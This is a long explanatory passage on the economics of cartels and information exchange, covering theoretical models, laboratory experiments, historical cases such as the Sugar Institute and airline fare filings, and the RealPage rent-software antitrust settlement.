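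Noise therefore has opposite effects in the two parts of the proof. It makes a firm's own sales less informative, which makes it harder to coordinate without communicating, but it also makes the rival's report harder to guess, which helps firms that communicate. The conditions are demanding. Each firm's sales must be noisy but closely correlated with its rival's, and the correlation must fall quickly when their prices differ. Otherwise, a firm could cut its price slightly without being detected. Awaya and Krishna aimed to identify some plausible circumstances in which communication matters, not all of them.

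### Reports that rivals can check later

In many real cartels, firms could eventually check each other's figures. *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2020) cites producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, who reported their sales monthly, and vitamin makers, who reported weekly. Reliable data from auditors, annual reports or trade statistics typically arrived about a year later. This raises the question of why firms bothered with the early reports, since a cheating firm could lie in them for about a year before the others could check.

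Spector's answer depends on lying being easier to detect than undercutting. Once the reliable data arrive, a false report is certain to be exposed, so the threat of a price war deters lies without a price war ever taking place. The same data can't prove that a firm undercut its rivals, because a shift in demand could have produced the same sales. Without communication, the firms may have to deter undercutting by fighting price wars even when demand caused the change in market share. If they exchange honest reports early, a firm that has sold too much can give up some sales in the following weeks. Members of the citric acid cartel did something similar when one of them was on course to exceed its annual quota.

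For some parameter values in Spector's model, firms can charge close to the monopoly price in every period only if they communicate. The comparison is narrower than Awaya and Krishna's because, among schemes without communication, it covers only those in which firms follow identical strategies and do not randomise. It also relies on a rather special demand function. But it raises a problem for rules based on the age of data, because a safety zone that permits the exchange of old sales figures may also let firms check what they secretly told one another months earlier.

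### Very patient firms

*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2011) seems to contradict Awaya and Krishna's result. A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Takuo Sugaya proved that this holds in almost all games where players see only private, noisy signals, even if they can't talk.

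The players in Sugaya's proof divide time into long phases. At the start of each phase, a player chooses to be generous or harsh to another player, and can reward or punish that player by changing this choice in the next phase. The players still have to communicate, but they do so through their actions. In a market, a firm might set an unusual price for a while, and its rival would gradually recognise the message from its own sales.

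Players also need enough different signals to draw these inferences. The theorem assumes that each player has at least twice as many possible signals as the total number of actions, added across all players. If each of two firms chooses among ten prices, each must be able to distinguish at least 40 levels of sales, though Sugaya notes that the proof needs only 30.

Both results can be true. Sugaya shows that, for a given amount of noise, firms can coordinate without communicating if they are patient enough. Awaya and Krishna hold patience fixed instead, and show that the lack of communication becomes an obstacle if sales are noisy enough. In the example above, raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the limit on the rival's reaction from 9 per cent to 99 per cent. The argument against coordination without communication then fails, because the rival has time to learn what is happening and the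 cheating firm cares about what follows.

At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a week's delay reduces the value of profits by only about a tenth of a per cent, which would put d near 0.999 for firms that set prices weekly. By that measure many firms are very patient, but new entrants, changes of management and products that go out of date all lower the effective value of d. Setting prices more often doesn't necessarily make coordination easier, because firms have fewer sales to learn from in each shorter period.

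Sugaya's theorem also shows only that a suitable set of strategies exists. It gives no reason to think two sales departments would both find it without discussing it. Edward Green, with Marshall and Marx (2013), returned to the question of when firms can reach collusive profits without communicating, and Awaya and Krishna cite that work for the view that communication helps a cartel choose among many equilibria. This view fits Harrington's model of price leadership and implies that communication could matter even to very patient firms.

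### Cartels that hid their own data

Some cartels limited the information their members shared, which suggests that more information does not always help a cartel. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes how makers of isostatic graphite passed a calculator around the table. Each secretly added its own sales, and from the total each could work out its own market share but nobody else's. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and a type of polyethylene used intermediaries to similar effect. Caution about antitrust rules is a poor explanation for this secrecy, because the firms were already breaking the law in more serious ways.

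Sugaya and Wolitzky distinguish three effects of better information on a cartel. It strengthens the cartel by making cheating easier to detect and by helping the cartel adjust its prices to market conditions. But it also weakens the cartel by helping a member choose the best moment to cheat.

The third effect dominates in their main model, where each firm sells only in its home market. In the cartel for choline chloride, another feed additive, European producers agreed to leave North America and North American producers agreed to leave Europe. A firm notices at once when a rival enters its home market, and it can set prices there without knowing about demand abroad. Detailed foreign data are therefore useful mainly for planning entry into a rival's market.

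Suppose a firm that invades its rival's market earns €1 million if demand there is weak and €3 million if it is strong, but then loses future profits worth €2.5 million. Weak and strong demand are equally likely. A firm that can't tell which it faces expects to earn €2 million by invading, less than it would lose, so it stays out. If strong demand tends to last and the firm can see its rival's recent sales, it can wait until those sales are high and then invade.

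Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2026), in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, studied a bidding ring that worked on a similar principle. When the ring feared that a member might defect, it kept the planned winning bid secret from the members who were supposed to lose. A member who wanted to undercut that bid had to guess how low to go, and risked losing the contract anyway. As Stigler argued, open bids help a ring detect cheating afterwards, but knowing the winning bid beforehand makes cheating easier.

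These cases only qualify the usual view. Sugaya and Wolitzky found only weak statistical evidence that cartels which divided up home markets also shared coarser data. In related work, they showed that full transparency is best for a cartel in some standard models with linear demand, whether the firms choose output or set prices for differentiated products. Selective disclosure may also be best for a cartel. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), an intermediary that knows the state of demand or costs maximises the firms' collusive profit by withholding part of what it knows.

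### What a ban would change

The models give different predictions for a ban on exchange, depending on what firms can see without one another's help.

| What firms can see for themselves | Likely effect of a ban on monitoring |
|---|---|
| Rivals' actual prices, soon after they change | Little |
| A shared but noisy signal, such as a market price | Little, unless the signal itself comes from an exchange |
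| Only their own noisy sales | Large, unless firms are very patient |
| Any entry into their home market | Little; a ban on detailed data may even help the cartel |

The first two rows follow from a result that Awaya and Krishna recall from earlier work. If all firms see the same relevant information, whether exact or noisy, communication does not enlarge the range of profits they can sustain, because they have nothing useful to tell each other. Two petrol stations that post prices on roadside signs are close to this case, as were the Norwegian grocers with their price hunters. To make monitoring harder in such markets, an authority would have to restrict observation as well as communication.

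A ban on exchanging information should do most to prevent coordination in markets like that of the American box makers in *Container*, who could learn a competitor's prices only by asking it. Awaya and Krishna's result suggests that in such markets even past sales figures that nobody can verify may matter a great deal to coordination. Penn State's *Collaborative research communication cartels and collusion*, which describes a research project building on their work, suggests limiting how often firms may exchange sales figures, for example to once a year instead of once a quarter.

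The privacy results matter more for evidence than for the ban itself. Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News that firms accused of price fixing can defend themselves by showing how little data they shared. The graphite makers, who revealed only a total, could have used this defense.

All four predictions concern monitoring, because the models take the collusive price as given. Two petrol stations that can read each other's signs can notice a price cut without talking, but they may still need to talk to agree on the collusive price.

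## What happened when rivals' communication or information changed

An experimenter can separate the problem of settling on a high price from the problem of detecting cheats by letting rivals see all of each other's prices but not letting them talk. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, set up such markets with 168 students in a University of Exeter laboratory.

Each student set the price for one firm in a market of two, four, six or eight firms. The firms sold an identical product that cost nothing to make, and the firm with the lowest price supplied all 300 hypothetical buyers, who would each pay up to 100. After every period, all the firms saw all the prices. Most groups played 29 periods without communicating, then 24 periods in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices.

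| Number of firms | Average selling price in silence | Average selling price with chat | Gain from chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

Silent groups of four or more firms earned almost nothing, although some of them could have sustained a high price. From the 20th period on, there was a five-in-six chance of another period. If that chance is used as the discount factor, the earlier formula implies that up to six firms could have kept the price at 100. Firms could also see at once if anyone undercut them. But they lacked a way to agree on the price and to trust that the others would charge it.

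Some students who could not chat tried to coordinate by posting a high price and hoping the others would follow. In markets with eight firms and no chat, the average posted price was about 29, but the lowest, which took all the sales, was about 1. Once they could chat, eight firms did about as well as two firms that could not.

Prices also stayed high after communication ended. In six other four-firm markets, where the students could chat at first but not later, prices averaged 89 during the chat and 67 after it closed, compared with 6 in four-firm markets that had not yet talked. Practice alone doesn't explain this, because groups that stayed silent throughout averaged less than 6 in their second phase. Six markets is a small sample, and prices did drift down once the talking stopped, but the result suggests that a ban may have less effect on firms that have already reached an understanding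 than on firms that have not. It also matters for damages, because courts often estimate an overcharge by comparing the cartel's price with the price after it ended, and that estimate will be too low if the later price is still too high.

Fonseca and Normann point out that firms have most reason to risk an illegal conversation where it would add most to their profits. In their experiment, talking added most in markets with four firms, because two firms could do fairly well without it. Fonseca, Li and Normann found no such peak in a follow-up experiment, *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (2018), where firms chose output instead of prices. Without talking, two firms again coordinated better than larger groups, but the gain from talking kept growing with the number of firms, up to six, by smaller and smaller amounts.

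### What the firms have to say

Firms that want to coordinate can propose a price, promise to keep to it, or threaten anyone who cuts it. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested which of these matters. Kühn also made the case for banning harmful communication. In the experiment, 346 students played a two-period game repeatedly, changing partners after each game.

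In the first period, two students who both chose a high price earned 60 points each. If one chose a medium price instead, that student earned 114 and the other lost 24. In the second period, they earned 120 each if both chose high, 90 if both chose medium and 30 if both chose low. If both chose high in both periods, each earned 180 in total. A student who cheated in the first period would earn a total of 204 if both then chose medium, but only 144 if both chose low. Only the harshest response, a low price, made cheating unprofitable, and it also reduced the earnings of the student who used it.

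By the tenth round without messages, only 4 per cent of students chose the high price in the first period. In the next ten rounds, different groups could communicate in different ways.

| Messages allowed | High prices in the first period |
|---|---|
| None | Stayed rare |
| Choosing proposed first-period prices from a menu | Rose briefly, then almost vanished |
| The same menu, plus a proposed response to cheating | Rose briefly, then fell to 12% |
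| Open chat before the game | Fell at first, then recovered to 72% |
| Open chat before the game and between periods | Common throughout |

Students using the second menu usually proposed responses too mild to deter cheating, even though it let them threaten the low price and so in principle offered everything they needed. In the open chat before the game, threats harsh enough to deter cheating were the most effective messages. Cooper and Kühn estimate that sending one made the sender 40 per cent less likely to cheat, and receiving one made the recipient 26 per cent less likely. A promise to behave well reduced cheating by 19 per cent, but only among students who made one.

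Students who had been cheated used the chat between periods to scold the cheats, often and at length, and this seems to have worked as a punishment in itself. Retaliation did become milder. Many economists would have expected the chat to undermine coordination, because a cheat could use it to talk the victim out of retaliating, which would make the original threat empty. Sales directors who meet for years may also care about being scolded, though a laboratory experiment can't establish how much this would matter to them compared with a large contract.

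These results suggest that a rule aimed only at talk about future prices would miss other important communication, such as warnings about how a firm will respond to low prices. Cooper and Kühn quote a document from the *Woodpulp* case in which Finnish producers warned that they would reconsider their policy on sales in Spain if they learned of prices below $360. Such a warning may help coordination even when everybody already knows the price.

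Although the menus failed, firms don't always need a full conversation to coordinate. In the experiments in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, two similar firms coordinated on a high price using only non-binding price announcements. Open chat added much more when there were more firms or the firms differed. A ban on private talk that still allows announcements would therefore do least to prevent coordination in markets with two similar sellers.

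### Plans, records and refusals

Competition authorities treat private talk about future plans as more dangerous than data on past conduct. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020) compared the two. Three firms chose how much to sell in each of three markets over 20 periods. Some groups saw what each rival had sold in each market, while others saw only the total. Some groups could also chat once, for three minutes, after the tenth period.

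| Information available | Average price, periods 11–20 |
|---|---|
| Totals only | 21.8 |
| Each rival's past sales | 23.7 |
| Totals and one chat | 33.8 |
| Each rival's past sales and one chat | 34.1 |

Without coordination the price should have been 20, and the price that maximized joint profit was 38. A single short conversation got most groups close to 38, and they mostly kept to their agreements until the last two periods. Records of past sales made little difference, although in a version with a fourth market they raised prices slightly but significantly when the firms couldn't talk.

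This supports the ranking of plans above records, but the design favours that result. Demand never changed, so even a firm that saw only totals could tell at once when somebody had sold too much. But in Awaya and Krishna's model, each firm's own sales were too noisy to reveal cheating, so reports of past sales could be very useful. Records may also make firms compete more. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which data on individual firms had this effect, perhaps because firms copied their most successful rival, which tended to be the one that sold most.

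European law expects a firm that receives a competitor's plans to distance itself openly. *Communicating Cartel Intentions* (Andres and Bruttel, 2024) provides some evidence that openness matters. Pairs of firms played ten rounds without communicating, and then each said whether it wanted to talk about prices. In some treatments, a chat window opened whatever they answered. Where at least one firm had declined, prices over the next ten rounds averaged 7.28 out of a possible 10 if the firms did not learn of the refusal, but 5.24 if they did. The second figure is about what firms charged when a refusal had kept the chat closed. Chatting after a refusal therefore raised prices only when the refusal was private. Because these pairs could still chat, the study doesn't show whether a firm that declines an illegal meeting would later find another way to cooperate.

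### Two cartels with visible prices

Chile's three largest pharmacy chains, which together had about 92 per cent of the market, could check each other's prices by sending staff into the shops, but they still struggled to raise prices. *Equilibrium Transition and Cartel Formation* (Hao 2026) follows their daily prices using records from the cartel case. By 2007 the chains were in a price war and selling many medicines below wholesale cost. In August the largest chain, Cruz Verde, began advertising how its prices for 685 medicines compared with those of its rival FASA. A court stopped the campaign on 6 November, and the price war ended.

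Over the next month the chains tried 42 times to raise the price of a medicine together and failed each time. The third chain, Salcobrand, started 39 of the attempts. On 9 December they succeeded with the help of their drug suppliers, which had begun to pass proposed prices and dates between them. One chain raised its price on the first day, and the other two followed in turn. If one failed to follow, the leader usually went back to its old price. The same method soon raised prices from below wholesale cost to about 22–25 per cent above it, and later increases took some to 43–48 per cent above. New increases slowed when the competition authority began to ask questions in March 2008, but prices that had already risen largely stayed up.

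The failed attempts are unusually good evidence that seeing prices is not enough for coordination, because the same three chains could see the same prices before and after the suppliers stepped in. The suppliers' involvement may not fully explain the later success, since the chains had also spent a month learning from their failures. The advertising ban had helped too. Hao estimates that being among the cheapest chains raised the odds of selling a medicine by 23 per cent before the ban and by only 6 per cent after it. With less to gain from being cheap, each chain had less reason to refuse an increase. This cartel was a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which rivals coordinate through a common supplier or other intermediary, so a ban only on direct contact between rivals would not have covered it.

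American sugar refiners could easily follow each other's public prices but could not see each other's discounts. In December 1927, firms with nearly all of the country's capacity for refining cane sugar formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute. Much of what economists know about its meetings comes from more than 500 pages of notes that Louis Placé, a vice-president of the McCahan refinery, wrote for his colleagues.

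By custom, a refiner's public price cut took effect at once, while an increase took effect a day later. Customers bought about a month's supply at a time, so after a cut they waited to see whether other refiners would match it. The others always did, often within minutes. A public cut therefore won almost no customers from rivals, and a refiner that wanted more business had to offer a discount in secret.

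Genesove and Mullin, in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, stress that the Institute made rules that exposed price cuts, but never fixed prices or set quotas. The first rule required refiners to announce their prices and terms openly and offer them to everyone. Most of the others targeted hidden discounts. A refiner could invoice good sugar as damaged, so the Institute required details of every sale of damaged sugar. A refiner could also give favoured customers longer to pay or let them take delivery late after prices had risen, so the Institute standardised both. A broker who also ran a warehouse could undercharge for storage, so the Institute forbade refiners to use such brokers.

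This transparency had drawbacks for the refiners. Large customers in Buffalo asked for delivery by barge and were ready to pay the higher railway rate, but the Institute refused because water freight made discounts easy to hide. As soon as it blocked one way of giving secret discounts, somebody found another, usually a less convenient one. Competition authorities face much the same difficulty when they restrict how rivals communicate.

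The Institute's members usually met weekly, which let them check a suspicion before acting on it. Its investigators once found an invoice that seemed to show the refiner Godchaux selling to a forbidden broker. Placé looked at it and concluded that it was only part of Godchaux's bookkeeping, and the Institute told its members about the mistake. In Green and Porter's model, firms can't make such checks, so they start price wars even though nobody has cheated. Because the refiners could check, they could respond more mildly. They often let a single violation pass once the offender stopped, and they usually matched a persistent one. If one refiner let customers take late deliveries, for instance, others did the same. Discipline broke down only in the South, where cheating was widespread.

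In nearly a hundred meetings, the Institute's members hardly ever inferred cheating from market shares, which were a worse guide than invoices and investigators' reports. The Institute also collected weekly figures on sugar that customers had ordered but not yet received. A large backlog suggested that a refiner was not enforcing the delivery deadline, so its rivals could relax their own deadlines before that refiner gained much.

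After the Institute began, refiners' margins rose by about 20–25 cents per hundred pounds, which more than doubled the share of the price that exceeded their costs. The gain was limited by imports of refined sugar, mostly from Cuba, which grew from less than half a per cent of American consumption to almost 15 per cent by 1933.

Antitrust law seems to have kept the refiners from fixing prices or output directly, but it left them a profitable substitute. They had first wanted to control production, but their lawyer told them they could not. In 1929 the refiner American twice proposed dividing the market by formula, and nothing came of it.

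In *Sugar Institute, Inc. et al. v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court reviewed a trial court decree that prohibited 45 practices. It kept the ban on sugar refiners agreeing to stick to announced prices, but removed three paragraphs that would have stopped them from reporting, relaying or giving advance notice of their prices. The Court attributed the harm to the agreement rather than to the announcements, which were an old custom of the trade. It also ruled that refiners who exchanged statistics on production, deliveries and stocks had to make them available to buyers.

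The government argued that announcing a price increase in advance invited rivals to follow it. Of 48 price changes attempted while the Institute operated, 38 ended in increases. The Supreme Court was not persuaded, but more than fifty years later the Justice Department made a similar argument about airline fares.

### Fares that nobody could buy yet

U.S. airlines sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which they owned. At least once a day, the company passed the fares on to all airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. Each entry gave a price, a route and a fare code. Footnotes could add a first ticket date, when the fare would go on sale, and a last ticket date, when it would end. In December 1992 the Justice Department sued the company and eight large airlines, alleging that they had used these entries to negotiate.

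Suppose two airlines both charge $200 on a route, and one wants to charge $240. It files a $240 fare that goes on sale in two weeks and marks the $200 fare as ending the day before. Nobody can buy the new fare yet, so the airline loses no passengers. If its rival files the same fare and dates, both prices go up together. If the rival files $220 instead, the first airline can change its proposal to match. If the rival does nothing, the first airline can postpone the increase or withdraw it.

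Airlines could also use the same entries to make threats. Suppose a rival is selling cheap tickets from an airline's main airport. The airline files an equally cheap fare, with a last ticket date, on a route that matters to the rival. It then puts the same unusual footnote label on its fares for both routes to link them. The rival can infer that the airline will end this discount when the rival ends its own. Airlines could thus do most of what the students in Cooper and Kühn's open chats could, including making proposals, counter-proposals and threats, using only price-list entries.

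The airlines argued that the dates helped travellers and agents plan. Some dates did, but a traveller gains little from a future fare that the airline changes several times and then withdraws. The case never went to trial. United and USAir settled when the government sued, and the other six airlines settled in March 1994, without admitting that they had broken the law.

The ten-year decree addressed the main parts of this system. Airlines could no longer circulate fares that were not yet on sale, so they had to stop using first ticket dates. They could give a last ticket date only in limited cases, such as a publicly advertised sale. They also could not use codes or footnotes to link fares on different routes or send other messages. The government targeted the announcements themselves, unlike the Supreme Court in the sugar case. Airlines could still see all current fares and match them within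 a day.

Amalia Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, found that fares fell in response to the investigation but rose again after the settlement. The airlines may have competed harder while the government was watching and then found other ways to coordinate. One method available immediately was to put a real increase on sale late in the week, when few people bought tickets, and withdraw it by Monday if rivals had not followed. This cost an airline only slightly more than posting a fare nobody could buy.

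Miller's study shows that the decree did not keep fares at the level they reached during the investigation. It can't show that the decree had no effect, because fares might have risen further without it. The rise in fares also doesn't show whether or how the airlines coordinated. Demand was also recovering from the recession of the early 1990s, which would have raised fares anyway.

Later evidence comes closer to identifying a particular substitute. *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden, 2022) searches transcripts of airlines' earnings calls with investors for talk of "capacity discipline", an industry phrase for holding back the number of seats. When all the large established airlines on a route had recently used such language, they offered about 2 per cent fewer seats on it.

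Investors have good reasons to ask about capacity, but the reduction in seats appeared only when all the competitors said the same thing. An airline that was simply carrying out its announced plan should have cut seats whatever its competitors said. The 1994 decree would not have stopped such talk, since it dealt with fares and expired in 2004. The study does not establish that airlines began talking this way because they had lost the use of ticket dates. The effect was also modest, at two per cent, though the last few seats on a full aircraft can matter a good deal to the price.

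### When buyers can see the data too

Customers could hear the airlines' calls and, in principle, see their future fares. A common defence of public information is that buyers will use it to find a better price, and studies of compulsory publication show that they sometimes do.

| Market | What became public | Change after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Danish ready-mixed concrete, from 1993 | Prices individual firms actually charged | Prices up 15–20% within a year |
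| Chilean petrol, from 2012 | Each station's current prices, on a website | Margins up about 9% on average |
| Israeli supermarkets, from 2015 | Each shop's prices, online | Prices down 4–5% |

Denmark's competition authority published the real prices of concrete, hoping to help buyers bargain. Until then, concrete makers had given customers individual, confidential discounts. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that prices rose after publication and the differences between firms' prices shrank, at a time when inflation was only 1 or 2 per cent. They concluded that neither a building boom nor a shortage of capacity explained the increase. Wet concrete isn't transported far, so each builder had few sellers to choose from, and publication exposed the discounts those sellers had been offering.

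Chilean petrol stations already displayed their prices at the roadside, but a government website made it much easier for both stations and drivers to check them all. The government introduced the website region by region, so Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, could compare stations already covered with others that were not. Margins rose most where drivers searched little, and rose least or even fell where they searched a lot. The disclosure law therefore helped or hurt buyers depending on how many of them used the website.

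Few Israeli shoppers would compare thousands of supermarket prices themselves. Ater and Rigbi's *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising* describes how newspapers and television used the new data to compare chains, and how discount chains quoted the results in their advertisements. A chain that cut its prices could then expect customers to notice. In Chile, by contrast, the pharmacies' price war ended when a court stopped that kind of advertising.

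How much rivals knew beforehand probably matters as well. An Israeli supermarket could always send somebody to walk round a competitor's shop, so it learned less from publication than the public did. The Danish concrete makers, by contrast, learned about discounts they could not have seen otherwise. Norway's grocery chains had "price hunters" collect similar information, but unlike publication in Israel, this gave shoppers no easy way to compare prices. A regulator therefore needs to know whether customers have access to the data, whether they or somebody acting for them will use it, and how much of it rivals already have.

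None of these three studies shows what happens when firms lose information. Prices that rose after publication might not fall if it stopped, because firms may remember what they learned, as the students did after their chat closed. The fall in pork and turkey prices after Agri Stats ended its reports is not a clean test of this either.

### A petrol retailer that lost its feed

An Australian case is closer to a test of what happens when data is removed, because one large retailer gave up its access while others kept theirs. A company called Informed Sources collected prices from the main petrol retailers' stations every 15 to 30 minutes and sent them to all subscribers. In 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued the company and several retailers. The ACCC argued that a retailer could use the service to propose a price increase, see rivals' responses almost immediately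 and reverse the increase if nobody followed.

The parties settled in December 2015. Informed Sources agreed to make the data available to consumers free and at the same time as retailers, and to offer it to other businesses on reasonable terms. Coles Express agreed to leave the service, but the other retailers could stay. The settlement therefore left the exchange open and relied on buyers to restore competition.

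Byrne, de Roos and colleagues found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that competition weakened and margins rose once Coles no longer had the same information as its rivals. This counts against the view that taking information away from firms must help buyers, and against the hope that giving drivers free data would be enough to protect them.

One possible explanation is price leadership, which doesn't require collusion. A retailer without the feed reacts more slowly, and its rivals know this. If it sets a higher price, they know the price will stay there for a while, and their best response is to raise their own prices somewhat. The retailer knows they will do so, which makes the higher price worth choosing.

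In the earlier market with two slightly different products, firms that set prices at the same time each charge €8 and earn €160 a week. If one firm must set its price first and the other sees it before responding, the first does best to charge about €8.29, and the second then charges about €8.07. Their profits rise to about €161 and €166, respectively. Each firm maximizes its own weekly profit without punishing or rewarding the other, yet buyers pay more than when neither firm could commit to a price.

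The Australian result doesn't show that the retailers found a new way to collude. Those that stayed with Informed Sources didn't need one, and Coles could still send staff to read its competitors' signs. The result also doesn't show what would have happened if the ACCC had closed the service to every retailer, because then no retailer would have had faster information than the rest.

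## Shared pricing software as a channel between rivals

Australian petrol retailers that subscribed to Informed Sources could see each other's prices. American landlords who used RealPage's rent-setting software mostly received recommended rents for their own apartments instead, but RealPage calculated these partly from records that competing landlords had sent it in confidence. The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the suit in January 2025.

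Landlords who use the same pricing software can charge rents that depend on their rivals' figures without ever seeing those figures. A rule that limits only what landlords tell each other would not prevent this, so the law also has to cover how the software uses their data.

### From a signed lease to a recommended rent

RealPage licenses three pricing products, AIRM, YieldStar and LRO. The Justice Department says AIRM and YieldStar took data from the software landlords use to collect rent and manage leases, including applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stronger enforcement, RealPage updated the data every night, and the data showed the rents tenants paid after any special deals.

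Advertised rents reveal less than lease records. If a landlord lists an apartment at $2,000 a month and quietly gives the tenant one month free, the real rent averages about $1,833 a month over the year. The discount appears in the lease record but not in the listing a competitor would read. Stigler thought rivals would struggle to detect secret discounts like this.

RealPage used landlords' data at two stages. During training, it used past records to build models that predict what tenants will do. One of AIRM's models predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for an apartment, and two predict whether a current tenant will renew, one before the landlord has approved a renewal offer and one after. At runtime, the program applies these models to a particular building and recommends a price for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments).

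Suppose 40 leases in a building end in June. If the models predict that 25 tenants will renew and that plenty of people will apply for the other 15 apartments, the program recommends a higher rent. It can do this using only the landlord's own records. If it also uses rivals' records when it generates the recommendation, it can take into account that the building across the road is nearly full and that its tenants are accepting increases. Otherwise the landlord could learn this only by asking a competitor. The complaint, reprinted by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), alleges that RealPage also used competitors' data to manage when leases expired, and that this helped landlords keep their pricing power.

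LRO worked differently, because it relied on data that landlords typed in themselves. Those data have sometimes included competitors' private figures.

### Data, rules and features

The government's case combined several possible harms that need different remedies. The simplest comes from pooled data. A landlord has less reason to offer a low rent if its software can use data showing that nearby buildings are full. A ban on using competitors' records would remove this advantage.

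A ban on sharing data would not remove the effect of a common pricing rule. The American Antitrust Institute gives the example of a program that recommends an arbitrary 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a city. Each landlord knows that its competitors are probably getting similar advice, so each can safely raise its rent by 10 per cent, even though nobody has shared any data.

The earlier market with two slightly different products shows why this could work. Without coordination, each firm charges €8 and earns €160 a week. If the software recommends a 20 per cent increase and both firms adopt half of it, they charge €8.80 and earn about €173 each. A firm that expects its rival to charge €8.80 would earn most by charging €8.20, but it would gain less than €4 a week over matching the rival's price. A firm that raised its price to €8.80 alone would earn only about €154. The recommendation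 therefore helps mainly because each firm expects the other to follow it, and once both do, neither has much reason to stop.

A third source of harm was that some of the software's features favoured increases whatever the models predicted. The complaint describes a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling", both derived from competitors' rents. The program did not recommend rents below the floor, but it could recommend rents above the ceiling. Suppose competitors' rents run from $1,500 to $2,000, and the models alone would suggest $1,400 in a weak month and $2,100 in a strong one, for an average of $1,750. With the same forecasts, the hard floor raises the weak month's figure to $1,500 and the average to $1,800.

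### What RealPage agreed to

The department and RealPage settled on 24 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved the settlement. It lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

The terms, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), read much like a technical specification for the software.

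| Subject | Requirement | The department's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime data | No non-public data from other owners' properties, with narrow exceptions | Each recommendation should depend on the landlord's own data and public data |
| Age of training data | At least 12 months, and not from active leases | Twelve months is the most common lease length |
| Rents in training data | Only in the model that predicts renewals after an approved offer | That model needs renewal offers, which are private |
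| Geographic detail in training | States for the three existing models, the whole country for later ones | States are usually larger than local rental markets |
| Surrogate data, borrowed for buildings with short records | Another owner's data only from a different urban area, and only until the building has two years of its own | New and small landlords can use the software without sharing data with local competitors |
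| Surveys of landlords | No new collection of private data for pricing | Surveys gave the software competitors' private data |
| Guardrails | Equal limits on increases and decreases, which the landlord chooses | The software should not favour increases |
| User control | No obstacle to rejecting a price and no reward for accepting one | Landlords should decide independently |
| Monitor | Three years, plus up to 18 months | Somebody must check the data, the features and RealPage's meetings with landlords |

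RealPage may keep using survey data it collected up to 30 September 2024. The department thought this would avoid disrupting parts of the software that did not threaten competition.

The rule on active leases is needed because some leases run longer than a year. RealPage may treat records in a database copy as inactive once the copy is at least 16 months old, which the department says excludes virtually all current leases. Even so, a 12-month-old record is only about one lease term old, much less than the several contract lengths in the European Commission's guidelines. The American limit is easier to defend if landlords never see the training data, because then they can't use the data to check who has offered a discount. A model trained on the data could still reflect how competitors' tenants respond to rent increases.

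Geographic limits address part of that concern. A model that can distinguish between cities might learn that tenants in Charlotte, for example, rarely leave when rents rise, and the software could use this for every landlord there. A model that can distinguish only between states would learn something much less specific. But the judgment counts the District of Columbia as a state, and the Washington rental market extends well beyond it, so the department's reasoning doesn't hold there.

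Surrogate data posed a similar risk. If two competing buildings lack a rental history and the program gives both the same borrowed demand curve, it will tend to recommend similar responses to changes in the market. RealPage is therefore not allowed to use the same data from another owner, or the same demand curve created without any lease data, for competing buildings in one urban area.

Under the feature rules, a landlord that lets recommendations go 5 per cent above the ceiling must also be able to let them go 5 per cent below the floor. In the example above, the lowest recommendation would be $1,425, and the average would fall from $1,800 to about $1,763. RealPage also can't lower the number of apartments the program aims to let, a change that would make apartments look scarcer and push up the recommended rent. Once a floor plan reaches its target occupancy, any further increase in the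 recommended rent must depend only on that building's own information.

According to the complaint, landlords discussed pricing strategies and private market data at RealPage's user group meetings. The company may also no longer host discussions of pricing strategies at these meetings, though it may still use them to explain how its products work.

### What the critics found

In commentary submitted during the public comment period, the American Antitrust Institute pointed out an ambiguity in the runtime ban. The ban covers data from properties whose owners differ from the owner of "a Subject Property". If that phrase means only the building being priced, the ban covers data from every competitor. If it means all buildings that use RealPage, the ban might cover only data from landlords who are not customers, and the software could go on using its customers' data much as before.

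The department's explanation supports the stricter reading. According to the department, each recommendation must depend only on public data and the owner's own private data. RealPage also agreed that a court may interpret the terms in light of their purpose of promoting competition, which makes the lenient reading hard to defend.

A second gap, which is harder to dismiss, is that the runtime ban does not cover data a landlord enters about a competitor's property. A landlord could therefore collect its rivals' leasing forecasts and type them in. The judgment expressly forbids RealPage from using such data for training, though the institute thinks otherwise, and RealPage may not pass the data to another owner. But the runtime exception remains, so the department's statement that recommendations depend "solely" on the owner's data and public data is too strong. The landlord would still have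 to get the forecasts from a competitor, which may itself be illegal, but to catch this the department would have to discover many small local exchanges instead of inspecting one program.

The institute also doubts that the training limits will have much effect. RealPage can combine year-old lease records with recent public data, such as Census Bureau figures or the local rents published by the property website Zillow. Under the judgment, public data also include what a landlord tells anyone who reasonably presents himself as a prospective tenant. That definition probably covers most advertised discounts, but not the rent a tenant finally negotiates.

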